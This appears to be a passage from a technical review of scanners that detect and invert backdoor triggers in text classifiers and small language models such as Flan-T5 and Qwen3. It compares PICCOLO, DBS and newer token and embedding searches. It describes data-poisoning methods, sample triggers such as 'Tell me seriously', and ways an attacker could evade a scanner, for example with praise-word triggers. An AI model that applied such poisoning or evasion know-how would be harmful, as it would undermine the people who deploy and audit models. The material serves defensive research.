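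Trigger length also contributes. For each length from 1 to 64 tokens (1 to 32 for Rotten Tomatoes), the hardening study measured the ASR of the best trigger DBS found in clean models. The average across lengths was 72% for IMDB, 91% for Yelp and 93% for Rotten Tomatoes. A typical Rotten Tomatoes sentence has 21 words, so many of its triggers were longer than the text they were meant to alter. Length can't explain the triggers of one to four words, however.

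These findings are consistent with the low false alarm rates of both scanners on TrojAI models, because a clean model can pass both scans and still have a trigger that is useful to an attacker. If a trigger for a two-label model has an ASR of 80%, the sentences it fails to flip are enough to keep its inversion loss at 0.14 or more, which is above the threshold of 0.1 that the hardening study gives for DBS. PICCOLO's main test requires a single word or pair with an ASR above 90%, so it misses a four-word trigger unless a word or pair from the trigger exceeds that ASR alone.

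### Do natural triggers cause the false alarms?

Reese and colleagues call the same problem in language models "natural trojans". They define these as unintended harmful behaviours that arise from patterns, biases or correlations in training data that nobody has tampered with. An ordinary pattern in the input acts as a "proxy trigger". For example, a model trained on text with stereotypes may produce a biased answer whenever a prompt has a certain wording. This definition covers more than classification, since the harmful behaviour can be any kind of output.

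Reese and colleagues found very few studies of natural trojans in language models, and the experiments in their chapter use only injected triggers. They measured the attention given to particular words in three copies of the language model Gemma-2. One copy had a backdoor triggered by "thick", another had a backdoor triggered by "seriously", and the third was clean. Each trigger word received more attention in the copy trained to respond to it than in the other two. They suggest a similar analysis for natural trojans. This may be harder, because a model that learned its trigger from ordinary data has no obvious clean counterpart for comparison.

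Reese and colleagues also propose a direct test of whether natural weaknesses cause false alarms, but leave it to future work. The test would score each clean model by how much its errors depend on something irrelevant to the correct label. In a classifier of satellite images, for example, the error rate for military facilities depended on the hour the photograph was taken. If a scanner flagged high-scoring clean models more often, that would link the weaknesses to the false alarms.

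The hardening study comes close to running this experiment for text. Its method searches a model for short triggers with an ASR above 80%, inserts them into training texts while keeping the correct labels, and trains the model on those texts. Two epochs on 5% of the training data cut the average ASR for the IMDB models from 72% to 8% and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. For Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp, the average ASR fell only to about 34%.

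Shen and colleagues then applied this training to the clean models in a set of 40 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI round 9, and scanned all 40 before and after.

| Scanner | Clean models flagged before | Clean models flagged after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 4 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| DBS | 3 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 0.90 | 0.975 |

The counts come from the published rates, which imply 24 clean and 16 backdoored models, although the paper describes 20 of each. Every false alarm disappeared after hardening, which supports the view that natural triggers caused them. The evidence is stronger for PICCOLO than for DBS, because hardening trained the models against triggers that DBS itself generated.

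Hardening clean models depends on their publishers' cooperation, because a defender doesn't know before a scan which models are clean and so can't harden only those. Shen and colleagues propose that everyone who publishes an honest model should harden it first. A defender could instead harden every suspect model, which also works well against injected backdoors. For three attacks, hardening reduced the ASR from 92–98% to 4–10%. But scanning a model afterwards would then provide little evidence of whether anyone had tampered with it.

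### When ordinary words outrank the trigger

Natural triggers also cause trouble in backdoored models, where they can hide the real trigger. The Flan-T5-small sentiment model that Li and colleagues poisoned with "Tell me seriously." is a clear example. They score a candidate $t$ for a supposed target label $y$ by

$$M_y(t)=\frac{1}{|D_{-y}|}\sum_{(x,s)\in D_{-y}}\big[p(s\mid x\oplus t)-p(y\mid x\oplus t)\big],$$

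where $D_{-y}$ contains the clean reviews from other classes and $s$ is the correct label of review $x$. The score runs from 1, when the model is certain of the correct label, to −1, when it is certain of the target. With two labels whose probabilities sum to 1, the average probability of the target is $(1-M)/2$.

Among single tokens for the positive class, "Effective" ranked first, with an average target probability of about 0.38, and "seriously" ranked 830th, with about 0.10. The clean model had similar top-ranked tokens, such as "loves", "masterpiece" and "captivating", with scores between 0.3 and 0.45.

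None of these tokens flips the average review alone, since their scores are all above zero, but the scores for the positive class show that groups of three do.

| Model | Candidate | Score | Average target probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | rolls deeply eficient (ranked 1st) | −0.9990 | 0.9995 |
| Backdoored | Tell me seriously (ranked 1,892nd) | −0.9883 | 0.994 |
| Clean | infectious thoroughly incontournable (ranked 1st) | −0.9967 | 0.998 |
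| Clean | overall crack incontournable (ranked 20th) | −0.9938 | 0.997 |

All of the clean model's top 20 candidates had a stronger effect than the real trigger did in the backdoored model. Any threshold on this score that the real trigger passes would therefore also flag the clean model. The best scores in the two models differ by only 0.0023, which Li and colleagues consider too little to tell the models apart.

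The real trigger, "seriously", did influence the ranking. It appears in 5 of the top 20 candidates for the backdoored model, always with words of praise, as in "MUST seriously rivet". A defender might notice the repetition, but "rivet" also appears in 5 of the candidates, and the defender couldn't tell from the scores which of the two words the attacker chose.

### Clean reference models and blacklists

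One remedy is to use a clean reference model, as PICCOLO and DBS both can. This steers the search away from words like "masterpiece" because they flip the clean model's predictions too.

Li and colleagues object that a defender who has a clean model could simply use it. This objection is especially strong when the loss includes a reference model, because that model has to assign the same labels as the suspect model, while a threshold can come from models for other tasks. The defender may still have a reason to scan, for example if the reference model is smaller and less accurate than the suspect model.

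A reference model also fails to exclude natural triggers that it does not share. Judging by the image experiments, a reference model trained on the same data should share many of them. A model trained on other reviews would probably still respond to "refreshing" but might ignore "tomatoes", so the search could return "tomatoes" as a suspected backdoor.

The defender can blacklist words that are typical of the supposed target class, which doesn't require a second model. Wallace and colleagues did this with sentiment words when searching for universal triggers. But a list of English opinion words would be incomplete here. The strongest candidates in the Flan-T5 models include the German words "hervorragend" ("excellent") and "begeistert" ("enthusiastic") and the French word "succès" ("success"), as well as English words that few people would think to bar, such as "Handy" and "rivet".

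The suspect model could be used to produce a longer list. Li and colleagues consider giving it each token alone and barring those that get the highest probability of "positive". For "seriously", the backdoored model's probability of "positive" was at least 0.98, so a probability threshold would probably delete the word the defender is looking for. This happens because poisoning has trained the model to treat part of the trigger as a positive word.

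Barring a fixed number of tokens doesn't solve the problem either. By this measure "seriously" ranked 521st, so the defender can bar at most 520 tokens without also barring it. Even if all 520 were among the 829 tokens that scored better in the search, another 309 would remain ahead of "seriously", so the search would have to keep at least 310 single tokens and try extending each one.

### Penalising movement towards the target class

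Li and colleagues instead look at how a candidate changes the model's internal representation of a review. Their method is a form of class subspace orthogonalisation (CSO), which the same group first developed for image classifiers. They assume that a word of praise makes a negative review resemble a positive one inside the model, while a trigger changes the label in a different way.

Write $\phi(x)$ for the vector at the last token in one of the model's middle layers, here the fourth decoder layer, when the input is review $x$. Inserting the candidate moves this vector by $\phi(x\oplus t)-\phi(x)$. For a clean review $x'$ from the supposed target class, the direction from the first review to the second is $\phi(x')-\phi(x)$. The penalty is the average cosine similarity between the two:

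$$C_y(t)=\frac{1}{|D_y||D_{-y}|}\sum_{x\in D_{-y}}\sum_{x'\in D_y}\cos\big(\phi(x\oplus t)-\phi(x),\;\phi(x')-\phi(x)\big).$$

The cosine is 1 when the candidate moves the review straight towards the target class, 0 when it moves the review at a right angle to that direction, and −1 when it moves the review directly away.

Suppose the representation has two dimensions, with a negative review at (−1, 0) and a positive one at (1, 0). The direction from the negative review to the positive one is (2, 0). A word of praise that moves the negative review by (0.8, 0.2) has a cosine of 0.97 with this direction, while a trigger that moves it by (−0.1, 1) has a cosine of −0.10. The penalty separates the two candidates even if the final layers turn both movements into the answer "positive".

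The image version of CSO measured the direction to the target class from the origin. Li and colleagues measured it from the original input instead, because a trigger acts on an input that already belongs to another class. This probably matters because positive and negative film reviews have much in common, and a vector from the origin to a positive review includes those shared features.

The search then minimises

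$$J_y(t)=M_y(t)+\lambda C_y(t),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda=50$, the ranking for the positive class in the backdoored model changes completely.

| Token | $M$ | $C$ | Rank by $M$ | Rank by $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 1 | 2,354 |
| adept | 0.371 | 0.368 | 3 | 4,350 |
| empowered | 0.424 | 0.389 | 6 | 6,854 |
| infectious | 0.437 | 0.238 | 7 | 554 |
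| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 830 | 2 |

"Effective" now has a total of 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6, and "seriously" has 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8. Li and colleagues call this implicit blacklisting, because words of praise drop down the ranking without anyone listing them. The full trigger stands out more than the single word, since its most common cosine values were slightly negative, while those of several top-ranking phrases were clearly positive.

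Nearly all of this improvement comes from the penalty $C$. The score $M$ can vary by at most 2, so a difference of 0.04 in $C$ outweighs any difference in $M$. Since "seriously" ranked second with a total of 5.8, at most one other token could have had a penalty below about 0.095. Ranking tokens by the penalty alone would have placed "seriously" almost as high.

A harmless word could in principle also rank well, because it moves the review very little toward the target class. Li and colleagues therefore use $J$ only to guide the search and judge the model by $M$. A harmless word leaves $M$ close to 1, so they would not flag the model because of it.

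CSO needs a few labelled reviews from each class, but no clean model. It is meant to address both false alarms and missed triggers by suppressing the ordinary features of the target class. In a clean model, a candidate can reach the target label only through those features, so suppressing them should leave little effect, whereas the trigger in a backdoored model still has an effect of its own.

Suppressing ordinary features may also hide some real backdoors. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, had tried a related idea on image models, where scanners could flag hundreds of clean models. They compared the features behind each recovered trigger with those that normally distinguish the two classes. This comparison removed 78–100% of the false alarms but increased missed backdoors by up to 30%.

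### Triggers made of target-class words

An attacker who knows about the penalty can choose a trigger that praises the film. Li and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-0.6B, with "magnificent" and "fabulous magnificent" as triggers for the positive class. They poisoned 2% of the training data and trained ten models for each trigger. The average ASR was 100%, and average accuracy on clean reviews stayed above 90%.

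CSO detected all ten "magnificent" models when it searched over real tokens and eight when it searched over embeddings. Neither version detected any of the "fabulous magnificent" models. Li and colleagues do not explain why a second word makes so much difference. The two words may move a review so directly towards the positive class that the penalty removes most of their effect.

Li and colleagues reply that the stronger attack produces a backdoor that is easy to notice in use. They inserted 20 other positive words, such as "outstanding" and "delightful", into negative reviews. In the "fabulous magnificent" models, these words had a median ASR of 0.42 and a maximum of 0.73. In models with the trigger "Tell me seriously", the median was 0.13 and the maximum 0.34. Users could therefore set off the "fabulous magnificent" backdoor by accident with ordinary praise. They also ran ONION, a filter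 that uses a language model to find and delete words that make a text less natural. It removed both trigger words from poisoned reviews, and accuracy on clean reviews fell by 4%.

This is a reasonable answer for an organisation that monitors its model and filters the inputs, but it doesn't help a defender who has to decide before deployment. The word test could partly help that defender, since it needs only the model and some negative reviews. However, Li and colleagues report no figures for clean models, so we don't know how high a median ASR is suspicious.

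### Is a natural trigger a false alarm?

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities* treats natural and injected triggers as equally dangerous because an attacker can exploit either. It defines a model as having a backdoor vulnerability if the model is accurate on normal inputs, one fixed change makes it mislabel most inputs of a class, and a person would still give the changed inputs their original label. This definition doesn't depend on how the weakness arose, so under it a scanner that flags a clean model because of "tomatoes" is correct.

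An attacker's capabilities support this view. Someone who downloads a public model can run PICCOLO on it with 40 reviews and obtain a working trigger without touching the training data. If text triggers transfer between models trained on the same data, as the image triggers did, the attacker may not even need the deployed model's weights.

TrojAI takes the other view and counts every alarm on a clean model as an error, because its detectors are meant to find tampering. An injected trigger is a reason to distrust the supplier and everything else they have provided, whereas a natural trigger suggests a flaw in the data. If all ordinary classifiers have natural triggers, as all 14 in the study did, a detector that flags them can't show which supplier is dishonest.

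Some natural triggers may also fail the condition about human judgement. For text, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities* approximates that condition by counting the inserted words rather than asking readers. A person who sees "giving four because" at the start of a Yelp review could reasonably expect a good rating. Relatedly, Li and colleagues think a sensible attacker would avoid words of praise because they look out of place in a negative review. Neither objection applies to "tomatoes", which is short and neutral and leaves the reviewer's opinion clear.

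The interpretation of the published error rates depends on which definition is used. Even without its dot product test, PICCOLO flagged 16 clean models in the round 6 test set, each because of a real word or pair of words. TrojAI scores all of these as errors, but an attacker could have tried any of those words on the corresponding model.

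## Do these methods work on recent language models used as classifiers?

In June 2026, Li and colleagues tested PICCOLO, dynamic bound-scaling (DBS) and several other scanners on small language models from the Flan-T5 and Qwen3 families. DBS raised false alarms on most of the clean models. PICCOLO worked fairly well on classifiers with two labels but missed most backdoors in those with seven. Neither recovered more than a few tokens of a three-token trigger. A much slower search over real tokens recovered almost all of the trigger tokens, although Li and colleagues designed that search themselves.

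### From generated text to a label

A generative language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. To turn it into a classifier, a developer adds an instruction and assigns one answer token to each class. For example, the prompt might be a film review followed by "What is the sentiment of this review?", with "positive" and "negative" as the answers. The predicted label is the answer with the higher probability. The inversion loss works as before because the defender can still measure the probability of an assumed target label.

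Reese and colleagues describe large language models in general as an unsolved security problem, partly because there are too many possible text inputs for traditional detection to be feasible. When a model is used as a classifier, the defender can try each label in turn, which is impossible when the harmful output is free text and the target is unknown. However, the number of possible triggers remains the same.

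Qwen3's vocabulary has over 150,000 tokens, about five times as many as BERT's, so each soft token needs about five times as many weights. Li and colleagues cut the vocabulary to about 58,000 tokens of English text, arguing that a sensible attacker would avoid foreign scripts because they stand out in an English prompt. The defender must also choose whether to place the trigger before or after the prompt's instruction.

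Developers often fine-tune these models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two narrow matrices, $B$ and $A$:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Li and colleagues used a rank $r$ of 8 and an $\alpha$ of 16. If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, LoRA trains 16,000 numbers in $B$ and $A$ instead of the million in $W$. Li and colleagues adapted only two kinds of matrix in the attention layers, so poisoning did not change the embedding table. LoRA does not hinder a trigger search, because gradients pass through $W'$ as they would through any other matrix.

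### Growing a trigger from real tokens

Li and colleagues built two searches around the penalised score from the previous section, which rewards candidates that flip the label and penalises those that make a text resemble the target class. One of them uses only real tokens and no gradients. For each supposed target label, it proceeds as follows:

1. Score every token in the vocabulary by itself and keep the best 20.
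2. Extend each of these with every token in the vocabulary, trying the possible orders, and keep the best 20 results.
3. Continue adding tokens until the best score improves by less than 5%.

The scanner then scores the model by the average margin of the top five candidates, where the margin is the target label's probability minus the correct label's. With two labels, it reports a backdoor if this average exceeds 0.9, which requires an average target probability above 0.95. With seven labels, it instead fits a distribution to the six lower margins and reports a backdoor if the highest is unlikely to come from that distribution.

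This greedy procedure can succeed only if part of the trigger scores well before the rest is in place. "Seriously" meets that condition in "Tell me seriously", since it ranked second among single tokens under the penalised score. The search might fail at the first step on an SOS trigger, which works only when every token is present, or on a phrase like the one in TrojAI model #22, where no single word or pair had a high attack success rate (ASR). Li and colleagues did not test triggers of this kind.

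*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, September 2025) introduced the search and tried it on ten Flan-T5-small sentiment models, five clean and five with the trigger "Tell me seriously." This version always stopped at three tokens, which happened to be the trigger's length, and used a simpler penalty. It also excluded about 3,000 tokens per label that the original Flan-T5 model already associated strongly with that label.

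"Seriously" ranked between second and fifth among single tokens in all five poisoned models. The paper lists pairs for three of them, and "Tell seriously" ranked first, fifth and eighth. In the two models with triples listed, the full trigger ranked first in one, ahead of "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously", and second in the other, behind "Overall some treat". On a plot of margins and error rates, the five correct combinations of model and target label were separate from the 15 incorrect ones. But Li and colleagues drew the boundary on that same plot, so the result does not show how well the boundary would work on new models.

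### Growing embeddings instead

The second search from 2026 adds free vectors to the end of the prompt instead of tokens. It starts with one vector of zeros, adjusts it with 200 steps of gradient descent, and then holds it fixed. It keeps adding vectors this way as long as each one improves the score by more than 5%. The decision rule is the same as for real tokens, but the search never converts the vectors to text, so it can't identify the words of a trigger.

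The embedding search flagged only 10 of 80 clean models, fewer than one would expect given that a free vector can usually flip a clean model's predictions. The penalty probably explains this, by blocking the easiest ways to produce the target label. Li and colleagues tested the token search without the penalty but report no such test for the embedding search.

### Detection on four models and two tasks

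The four models were Flan-T5-small, Flan-T5-large, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. Even the largest, Qwen3-4B, is small by current standards, with four billion parameters. One task was to label film-review sentences as positive or negative. The other was to sort Yahoo Answers questions into seven topics, with "politics" as the attacker's target.

Li and colleagues used two triggers, "Tell me seriously" and the rare token "mb", and planted each in two ways. In dirty-label poisoning, they added the trigger to texts from other classes and changed the labels to the target class. In clean-label poisoning, they added it only to texts already in the target class, so every label stayed correct. They trained ten poisoned models for each attack and ten clean models for each task, using different random samples of the training data.

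The table adds up the results for the four attacks at the higher poisoning rates. Each cell gives the number of backdoored models detected (out of 40), followed by the number of clean models flagged (out of 10). A detection counts only if the scanner also identifies the right target label.

| Model | Task | DBS | PICCOLO | Embedding search | Token search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-small | Sentiment | 12, 7 | 31, 0 | 39, 1 | 39, 0 |
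| Flan-T5-large | Sentiment | 31, 8 | 27, 6 | 32, 1 | 37, 2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Sentiment | 12, 10 | 37, 0 | 39, 1 | 39, 1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sentiment | 19, 4 | 25, 0 | 32, 1 | 37, 0 |
| Flan-T5-small | Topics | 15, 6 | 19, 2 | 35, 0 | 38, 0 |
| Flan-T5-large | Topics | 9, 1 | 8, 0 | 35, 3 | 37, 1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Topics | 5, 9 | 7, 0 | 34, 1 | 40, 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Topics | 15, 9 | 1, 0 | 35, 2 | 38, 1 |

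The token search detected 305 of the 320 backdoored models, and the embedding search detected 281. Lower poisoning rates made little difference to the token search. On Qwen3-0.6B, it detected 72 of 80 models at the lower rates and 79 at the higher ones.

DBS flagged 54 of the 80 clean models, so an alarm from it is little evidence of a backdoor here. On Qwen3-4B with seven topics, it flagged nine of the ten clean models and named the right target in 15 of the 40 backdoored ones. Guessing among the seven labels would have been right about six times, so the search picked up some trace of the backdoor, but a defender could not have told it apart from the false alarms.

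PICCOLO's failures depend more on the task than on the age of the model. Across the four models, it detected 120 of 160 backdoors in the sentiment task and 35 of 160 in the topic task. On Qwen3-0.6B, it detected 37 in the sentiment task and 7 in the topic task. One possible reason is that the right target is harder to identify among seven labels than between two.

PICCOLO's dictionary doesn't contain "mb", so the scanner could not return that trigger. Yet it detected 39 of the 40 Qwen3-0.6B sentiment models poisoned with it, across both poisoning rates, and flagged none of the ten clean ones. It must have responded to some other effect of the poisoning.

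### How much of the trigger each search recovered

Li and colleagues measured recovery by the share of the trigger's tokens that appear in the returned fragment. Ten models with the trigger "Tell me seriously" give 30 tokens to recover. For Qwen3-4B with seven topics, the results for the two kinds of poisoning were:

| Method | Clean-label (of 30) | Dirty-label (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Token search | 25 | 30 |
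| UAT | 8 | 0 |
| PICCOLO | 2 | 1 |
| DBS | 0 | 1 |
| GBDA | 0 | 0 |

Results were similar in the other settings. Across all four models and both tasks at the higher poisoning rates, the token search recovered 451 of 480 tokens, compared with 81 for UAT, 31 for PICCOLO, 22 for DBS and 9 for GBDA. UAT probably beat the other gradient methods because it works with real tokens throughout and so has no relaxation gap.

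DBS also failed to recover the single-token trigger "mb" from any of the 20 poisoned Qwen3-4B topic models. This is a poor result, because a defender could find such a trigger by testing every token in turn.

The recovery scores seem to assume that the defender knows the target label. Without its penalty, the token search found "mb" in 37 of 40 Qwen3-0.6B topic models but didn't identify the right label for any of them. The assumption matters little for the penalised version, which almost always identifies the right label. A score of 25 out of 30 also doesn't show how many complete triggers the search found, since the five missing tokens could come from two models or from five.

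### Run times

Li and colleagues timed each method on one NVIDIA A100 data-centre GPU, with Qwen3-0.6B on the sentiment task. The table shows these times beside the results for the same model and task at the higher poisoning rates.

| Method | Minutes per model | Backdoors detected (of 40) | Clean models flagged (of 10) | Tokens of "Tell me seriously" recovered (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | 8 | 12 | 10 | 0 |
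| Embedding search | 20 | 39 | 1 | – |
| GBDA | 20 | – | – | 0 |
| PICCOLO | 60 | 37 | 0 | 6 |
| UAT | 75 | – | – | 8 |
| Token search | 1,400 | 39 | 1 | 55 |

For this model and task, the token search takes 70 times as long as the embedding search, an extra 23 hours, and does not detect more backdoors, but it does give the defender the text of the trigger. PICCOLO also does well here if the defender only needs to know whether the model has a backdoor.

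The cost of the token search rises with the number of labels $K$ and the length of the trigger $J$. If scoring every single token takes time $\mathcal T$ and the search keeps $N$ candidates, the total is about

$$K\Big(\mathcal T+N\mathcal T\sum_{j=2}^{J}j\Big).$$

With two labels, three tokens and 20 candidates, the formula gives 202 scans of the vocabulary at about seven minutes each. At the same speed, seven labels would take about 3.4 days, and a seven-token trigger with two labels about 5.2 days. The formula slightly underestimates the number of scans, because the search stops at three tokens only after trying a fourth.

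A defender could save time by running the embedding search first and then running the token search only for the label it identifies. This would halve the token search's work with two labels and cut it by six-sevenths with seven. But if the embedding search missed a backdoor, as it did in 39 of 320 models, the defender would never run the token search for it.

Neither time includes choosing the penalty's strength and the layer where it is measured. To choose them, Li and colleagues fine-tune 20 copies of the suspect model, plant a known trigger in ten of them, and run the embedding search on all 20 for each strength they test. At 20 minutes per run, testing each strength takes more than six hours.

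The token search takes longer on larger models, but the time grows more slowly than model size. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, applied the search in October to models of up to 12 billion parameters. The backdoor in these models made summaries longer than the user had asked for, so the search maximised response length instead of the probability of a label. It recovered 52 of 60 trigger tokens from Qwen3-8B and 54 of 60 from Gemma3-12B. One scan of the vocabulary took 12 to 17 minutes on Qwen3-8B and 7 to 10 on Qwen3-0.6B. The whole defence, including choosing the settings, would take two to three days on one processor for Qwen3-8B.

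### Is the comparison fair?

Li and colleagues ran the older scanners themselves, starting from the published code. According to their appendix, they ran DBS for 500 iterations instead of 200 and set PICCOLO to search for three words, which should have helped both. They also lowered PICCOLO's learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3, explaining only that they had to adapt the code to new models.

The decision thresholds are a bigger concern. Li and colleagues list no new thresholds in their appendix and write that all other settings follow the original code. Shen and colleagues set a separate threshold for each TrojAI task, and a value carried over from BERT-era classifiers could easily be wrong for Qwen3. Refitting the threshold might remove many of the false alarms, but only if clean and backdoored models reach different losses, and Li and colleagues do not publish the losses.

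PICCOLO's dot product test has a similar problem, since its threshold of 170 depends on the scale of the model's internal values. Li and colleagues corrected for scale in another scanner, *CLIBE*, by reducing the size of its weight changes, because Qwen3's largest weights are about nine times BERT's. They report no such correction for PICCOLO. Even with this correction, *CLIBE* flagged every clean model in four of the eight combinations of model and task, so it may still have been badly calibrated.

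Li and colleagues also assume the defender has no clean reference model, so they probably ran both older scanners without one. That is a reasonable test of their scenario, but it removes the part of DBS that steers the search away from ordinary sentiment words.

Thresholds can't explain the recovery results, because a scanner returns the same tokens whatever the threshold is. The gap between 451 tokens and 22 is therefore better evidence that DBS does not find real triggers in these models than the detection counts are. The same is true of PICCOLO's recovery results for "Tell me seriously", but not for "mb", which its dictionary excluded.

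The tests also cover only two triggers, one of which the researchers had used to develop the method. The ten models in each group differ only in their training samples, so they are closer to repeats of one experiment than to ten independent attacks. With ten clean models, finding no false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 26%. The published recovery tables also probably contain a copying error, because the results for two variants of the token search are identical across three combinations of model and task. This error would affect the comparison between penalties but not the results for DBS or PICCOLO.

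### Why full output probabilities make inversion easier

The large vocabulary alone can't explain why DBS fails. SODA, Skapars and colleagues' method for reconstructing a language model's input, also searches over softmax mixtures of the whole vocabulary. It exactly recovered 93% of random three-token inputs to Qwen-2.5-0.5B and 94% to Qwen-2.5-3B, which both have vocabularies of 151,936 tokens.

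The optimiser explains part of the difference. SODA constantly pulls the token scores back towards zero, resets Adam's running averages every 50 steps and restarts from random scores every 1,500. It also omits Adam's standard correction to its early steps. On a smaller model, keeping the softmax but removing all these changes cut the recovery rate from 79.5% to 23.4%, no better than a search over free vectors (24.6%). SODA also ran for up to 100,000 steps, while Li and colleagues ran DBS for 500.

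The larger difference is in what the two searches try to match. Write $p(\cdot\mid x)$ for the model's probabilities for every possible next token after the input $x$. For a single output token, SODA looks for the input $x'$ that minimises

$$d\big(p(\cdot\mid x'),\,p(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $x$ is the unknown original and $d$ is a measure of distance. The defender already has the second set of probabilities, which for this smaller model contains 50,257 numbers. The distance is zero for the original input, and in the tests SODA found no other input that brought it to zero. A low enough loss therefore identifies the right answer.

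A trigger search has no such target, because the defender knows only that the probability of one label should be high, and many fragments can achieve that. In the Flan-T5 model from the previous section, 1,891 three-token candidates scored better than the real trigger, so even a perfect optimiser of that score would return the wrong text.

Skapars and colleagues measured this effect by hiding part of the model's output from SODA. When SODA had only the model's single output token, 98.2% of the inputs it reported as successful produced the same output but were not the original. When it also had the scores of the two most likely tokens, none of the inputs it reported were wrong. Scores helped more than extra output text. For inputs of up to three tokens, SODA recovered 16.7% from 100 output tokens without scores, and 91.8% from one output token with the scores of the 100 most likely tokens.

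A model's internal state is an even more informative target. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, reconstructed ten-token inputs to GPT-2 from its last-layer vectors, one per position. For each token in turn, they optimised a free vector, then tested the nearest real tokens on the model. This kind of projection often fails in trigger inversion, but here each candidate could be checked against a known vector. The method recovered 66.9% of inputs exactly when it tested up to 2,000 tokens per position, and 97.5% with up to 10,000 tokens and twice as many optimisation steps. Wrong tokens were easy to recognise because their error was about ten orders of magnitude larger than that of correct tokens.

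SODA can recover backdoor triggers when it has the model's scores for the harmful outputs those triggers produce. Skapars and colleagues used it this way to find six triggers in a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, including "older filter then brands external", each in under 1,000 steps. A defender checking a classifier before deployment has never seen the backdoor activate, so they don't have these scores.
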